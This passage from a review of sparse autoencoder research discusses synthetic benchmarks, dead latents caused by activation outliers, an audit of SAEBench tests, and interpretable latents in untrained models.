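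Matryoshka usually kept its lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the settings, but they changed one setting at a time and never removed the trees. They also suggest building synthetic datasets under different hypotheses about representation to see which one makes autoencoders behave as they do on language models.

### A mismatch with a small language model

Conjecture had already tried a comparison of this kind in its 2022 report. After finding three signs of good settings on synthetic data, the team looked for the same signs in a six-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. If the synthetic data were a good model of real activations, the plots from the two should have looked alike.

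The patterns seen on synthetic data didn't hold in the language model. No latents died, even in the largest dictionaries, and the losses had no clear peak to mark the right dictionary size. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed much less than they had on synthetic data.

The team listed possible reasons, several of which synthetic data could reproduce. Real activations might contain noise, or a feature's direction might vary slightly from one activation to the next. The model might have far more features per dimension than the synthetic data, which had two. The neuron activations the team studied were also mostly positive, while the synthetic directions had equal numbers of positive and negative entries. Other possible reasons were unrelated to the data, such as dictionaries that were still too small or training that had stopped too early.

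Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, later wrote that he strongly suspected the language-model autoencoders were undertrained, and that a follow-up post from April 2023 addressed this. If he is right, the mismatch is weak evidence about whether the synthetic data was realistic. Undertraining would also cast doubt on an estimate that a model with 256 dimensions might represent more than 100,000 features. The estimate relied on the absence of dead latents, but an undertrained autoencoder may not have had time to lose its surplus latents. Sharkey regretted publishing the number because many people read too much into it despite the caveats.

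He also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents. With the same coefficient and the same total activation, an autoencoder with eight times as many latents had only an eighth of the penalty. This alone would make larger dictionaries seem to need larger coefficients, which is what the team had reported for its synthetic data.

Low agreement between dictionaries is harder to dismiss, because later work found it too. Chanin cites a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose, in which autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their latents. A realistic generator should reproduce this low agreement.

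### Calibrating a test of sparsity

Synthetic data can also calibrate a measurement before anyone applies it to a real model. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, wanted to know whether real activations are sums of a few directions. They fitted a dictionary with an L1 penalty λ, searching for the best coefficients for each activation instead of using a simple encoder. Their preferred measure was the normalised loss:

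$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|a-\hat a\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i c_i\big]}{\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i c_i\big]}$$

If the reconstruction is perfect and all active coefficients are equal, the measure equals the number of active features. Unequal coefficients lower it. For example, if five active features have coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the coefficients add up to 2.5 on average and the largest averages 0.83, so the measure gives 3. Reconstruction errors raise it.

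On synthetic data with a known number of active features, the measure was close to the true number below about 20 and levelled off above that. Counting the nonzero coefficients overestimated the number. The normalised loss also separated three datasets built from sparse features from three that were not.

Deng and colleagues then applied the measure to the token embeddings of several small models, including BERT, GPT-2 and models trained on simple children's stories. The values were far below that of Gaussian noise and within the range where the measure had worked on synthetic data. In four small BERT models, every layer looked sparse. The embeddings were the sparsest, and the last layers were sparser than the middle ones.

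This is evidence that activations have structure, but it doesn't establish the full hypothesis, because Gaussian noise is an easy alternative to reject. Features on circles would probably pass the test too, since a dictionary that divides a circle into short arcs needs only one or two active directions per point. The researchers also warn that performance may get worse when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sparse sums then start to look Gaussian. Superposition would be strongest in that case.

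### Adding one property of real activations

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) changed synthetic data until it reproduced a failure seen in real models. With the same settings, an autoencoder for GPT-2 had almost no dead latents, while 72% of the latents were dead in one for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. In models whose autoencoders had many dead latents, a few activation dimensions had large values that hardly changed between inputs.

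The explanation starts before training. The autoencoder's offsets are zero at first, so a latent with encoder direction *w* gives an activation *a* the score

$$w\cdot a = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(a-\mu)$$

where μ is the average activation. The term *w* · μ is the same for every input. If it is negative enough, no input can raise the score above zero, and the latent is dead from the start.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder directions, the constant term is roughly normal across latents, and the varying term is roughly normal across inputs. The standard deviation of the constant term is γ times that of the varying term. In 100,000 samples, the varying term reaches about 4.26 of its own standard deviations, so a latent is dead if its constant term lies below minus that amount.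 The share of such latents is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. This gives practically zero for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5, 34% for γ = 10 and 46% for γ = 40. It can't exceed 50%, because half of the latents have a positive constant term. TopK adds a second way to die. When γ is large, the same *k* latents have the highest scores on every input, so with five active latents out of 100, up to 95% could be dead.

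The synthetic data has 100 random feature directions in 50 dimensions. Exactly five features are active in each sample, with coefficients of at least 0.5, and a constant is added to one dimension. As the constant grew, the share of dead latents rose steadily and closely followed the formula. Across 454 combinations of real models and layers, γ also predicted which would start with more dead latents. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents whose scores are always negative and 0.89 for those that TopK never selects because other latents score higher.

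An autoencoder could in principle learn to subtract μ through its decoder offset, but Simon and colleagues found that this happens very slowly. With γ at 30 or more, the offset had learned only 50–70% of the average after two million training steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead. When they froze the offset, latents with permanently negative scores never recovered. The auxiliary loss for dead latents didn't make the offset learn faster, so it helped at moderate γ but not in the worst cases.

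The remedy is to start the offset at the average activation. In synthetic data with γ = 40, this almost eliminated dead latents and raised MMCS from 0.38 to 0.97. Random latents would score about 0.35, so without the remedy the autoencoder had learned almost nothing about the features. The remedy also reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 83% to near zero in ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to below 5% in AlphaFold3. In ESM3, an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and the remedy captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no remedy captured 73.

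This is unusually good evidence that a synthetic result carries over, because the formula predicted differences between real models and removing the cause removed the failure. The one exception was the DNA model Evo1, where 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training with the remedy in place. Four of the 4,096 principal components of its activations accounted for 99% of the variance, so TopK could only ever select a few of the latents. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction fixed this.

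The study also shows that synthetic data can reproduce a symptom without reproducing its cause. Autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench have dead latents too, mainly at low L0. But the benchmark's constant offset has a length of only 0.5, compared with an average activation length of 28, so those latents must be dying for another reason. The small offset also means that the benchmark can't be used to find problems caused by a large one. This limitation matters less for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried.

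### An audit of the tests for real models

Researchers who want to check a synthetic result on a language model need a test that is reliable on language models. Chanin's 2026 audit examines six SAEBench tests in three ways, one of which uses synthetic data.

Two of the tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR tests whether removing a few latents can rid a profession classifier of gender bias. TPP tests whether removing the latents for one profession leaves the classifiers for other professions intact.

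Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with different random seeds. Scores varied by about 0.2% of their average on a version of probing that uses 113 classification tasks, and by 39% on TPP with ten latents removed. On SCR with 500 latents removed, the average score was 0.35, and two autoencoders' scores from a single run would have to differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be meaningful.

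He then tracked the scores during training on Gemma 2 2B. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training continued, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. He also trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance would explain, and four of those measured reconstruction. For several SCR and TPP settings, a different variant scored best with each seed.

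For the third check, he trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench-16k and compared their test scores with their MCC and F1. He replaced concepts such as professions with known features, using four sibling features from one tree for TPP and two features from different trees for SCR. The probing tasks tested whether a feature, or a logical combination of features, could be identified as active. Combinations matter because a human concept may not match a single feature. For example, the letter L might be represented by separate features for capital and lowercase.

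| Test | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with MCC | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The table covers features frequent enough that the autoencoders should have latents for them. Results from probing for combinations of features tracked MCC well. Probing for single features was too easy to show differences among the better autoencoders. Almost all of them exceeded 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. With ten latents removed, TPP was almost unrelated to MCC, and the perfect oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

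Like any synthetic result, the synthetic check depends on the generator. When Chanin changed how often features fired or how much their strength varied, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. He used only one seed for each variant, so some of the range may be noise. The case against SCR and TPP is convincing mainly because both also failed on a real model. Tests that need real text or a working language model, such as automated description and causal editing, can't be checked on synthetic data.

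The audit weakens the evidence for the first two of the five patterns, because they are based on SAEBench, whose scores include SCR and TPP. Unreliable tests may also be why different Matryoshka weights scored best on TPP and SCR in the study of feature hedging.

More reliable scores can also miss a serious fault. When Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, its probing and automated-description scores hardly changed, because both depend only on when latents fire. Its causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and its TPP and SCR scores fell to about zero. TPP and SCR can therefore detect severe damage, even though they rank working autoencoders poorly.

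### Interpretable latents from untrained models

A high score may also reflect the text rather than anything the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They then had a language model describe samples of latents and tested the descriptions.

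The latents of the random models were about as easy to describe as those of the trained ones, and reconstruction scores were broadly similar. But scores were much worse in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. The autoencoders therefore seem to need some regularity in the input, but not a model that has learned to use it.

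The additive formula suggests why. Multiplying an activation by a matrix changes the feature directions but not the coefficients, so a random layer can pass on sparse structure that was already in the text, such as which word is present. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in a small example with three sparse features in two dimensions, the structure was still visible after the data passed through a random non-linear network. Heap and colleagues write that random networks may also create or strengthen such structure, and they do not settle which explanation matters more.

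The latents did differ in one respect that the usual scores don't measure. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, latents were tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

So an autoencoder could recover the true features of a model's activations, as synthetic tests measure recovery, and still reveal little about what the model learned. The finding also suggests that Deng's sparsity test would be stricter with a random transformer as the control, because that alternative is harder to rule out than Gaussian noise.

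Some scores do better at a related task, distinguishing trained autoencoders from untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares the two kinds on CLIP, a model that links images and text. Scores that match latents with annotated concepts dropped sharply when an untrained autoencoder replaced the trained ones. One score for how consistently a latent responds to a single concept barely changed, and another measure rose. The scores that use annotations can't assess latents for concepts that nobody has labeled.

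### What a synthetic result can justify

A synthetic result can justify rejecting a method, but it is safer to reject a quality score this way than an autoencoder design. A score that ranks a perfect autoencoder below flawed ones is defective on that data, and its users need a reason to trust it on other data. Rejecting a design takes more evidence, because poor settings or unusually hard data could have caused the failure. BatchTopK failed on Korznikov's data but did fairly well on SynthSAEBench, so neither result is enough to decide whether to use it on a language model. The case for rejecting a design would be stronger if it failed on many plausible datasets, with settings tuned for each.

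Synthetic data can also support an explanation, because the experimenter can change one suspected cause while keeping everything else fixed, which is rarely possible in a trained model. The explanation still needs a test in the real model. Simon and colleagues could test theirs by subtracting the average activation there. In the absorption study, the test was to remove the "starts with S" direction from the latent for "short", which also removed that latent's effect on spelling.

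When no such intervention is available, a synthetic result can still provide a prediction, which is most useful if it could easily turn out wrong. The theory of hedging predicted that adding latents would change the existing ones along the new directions, and researchers then observed this in Gemma 2 2B. Predictions about scores are riskier, since the changes that Claude found greatly improved F1 on SynthSAEBench but had mixed results in early trials on language models.
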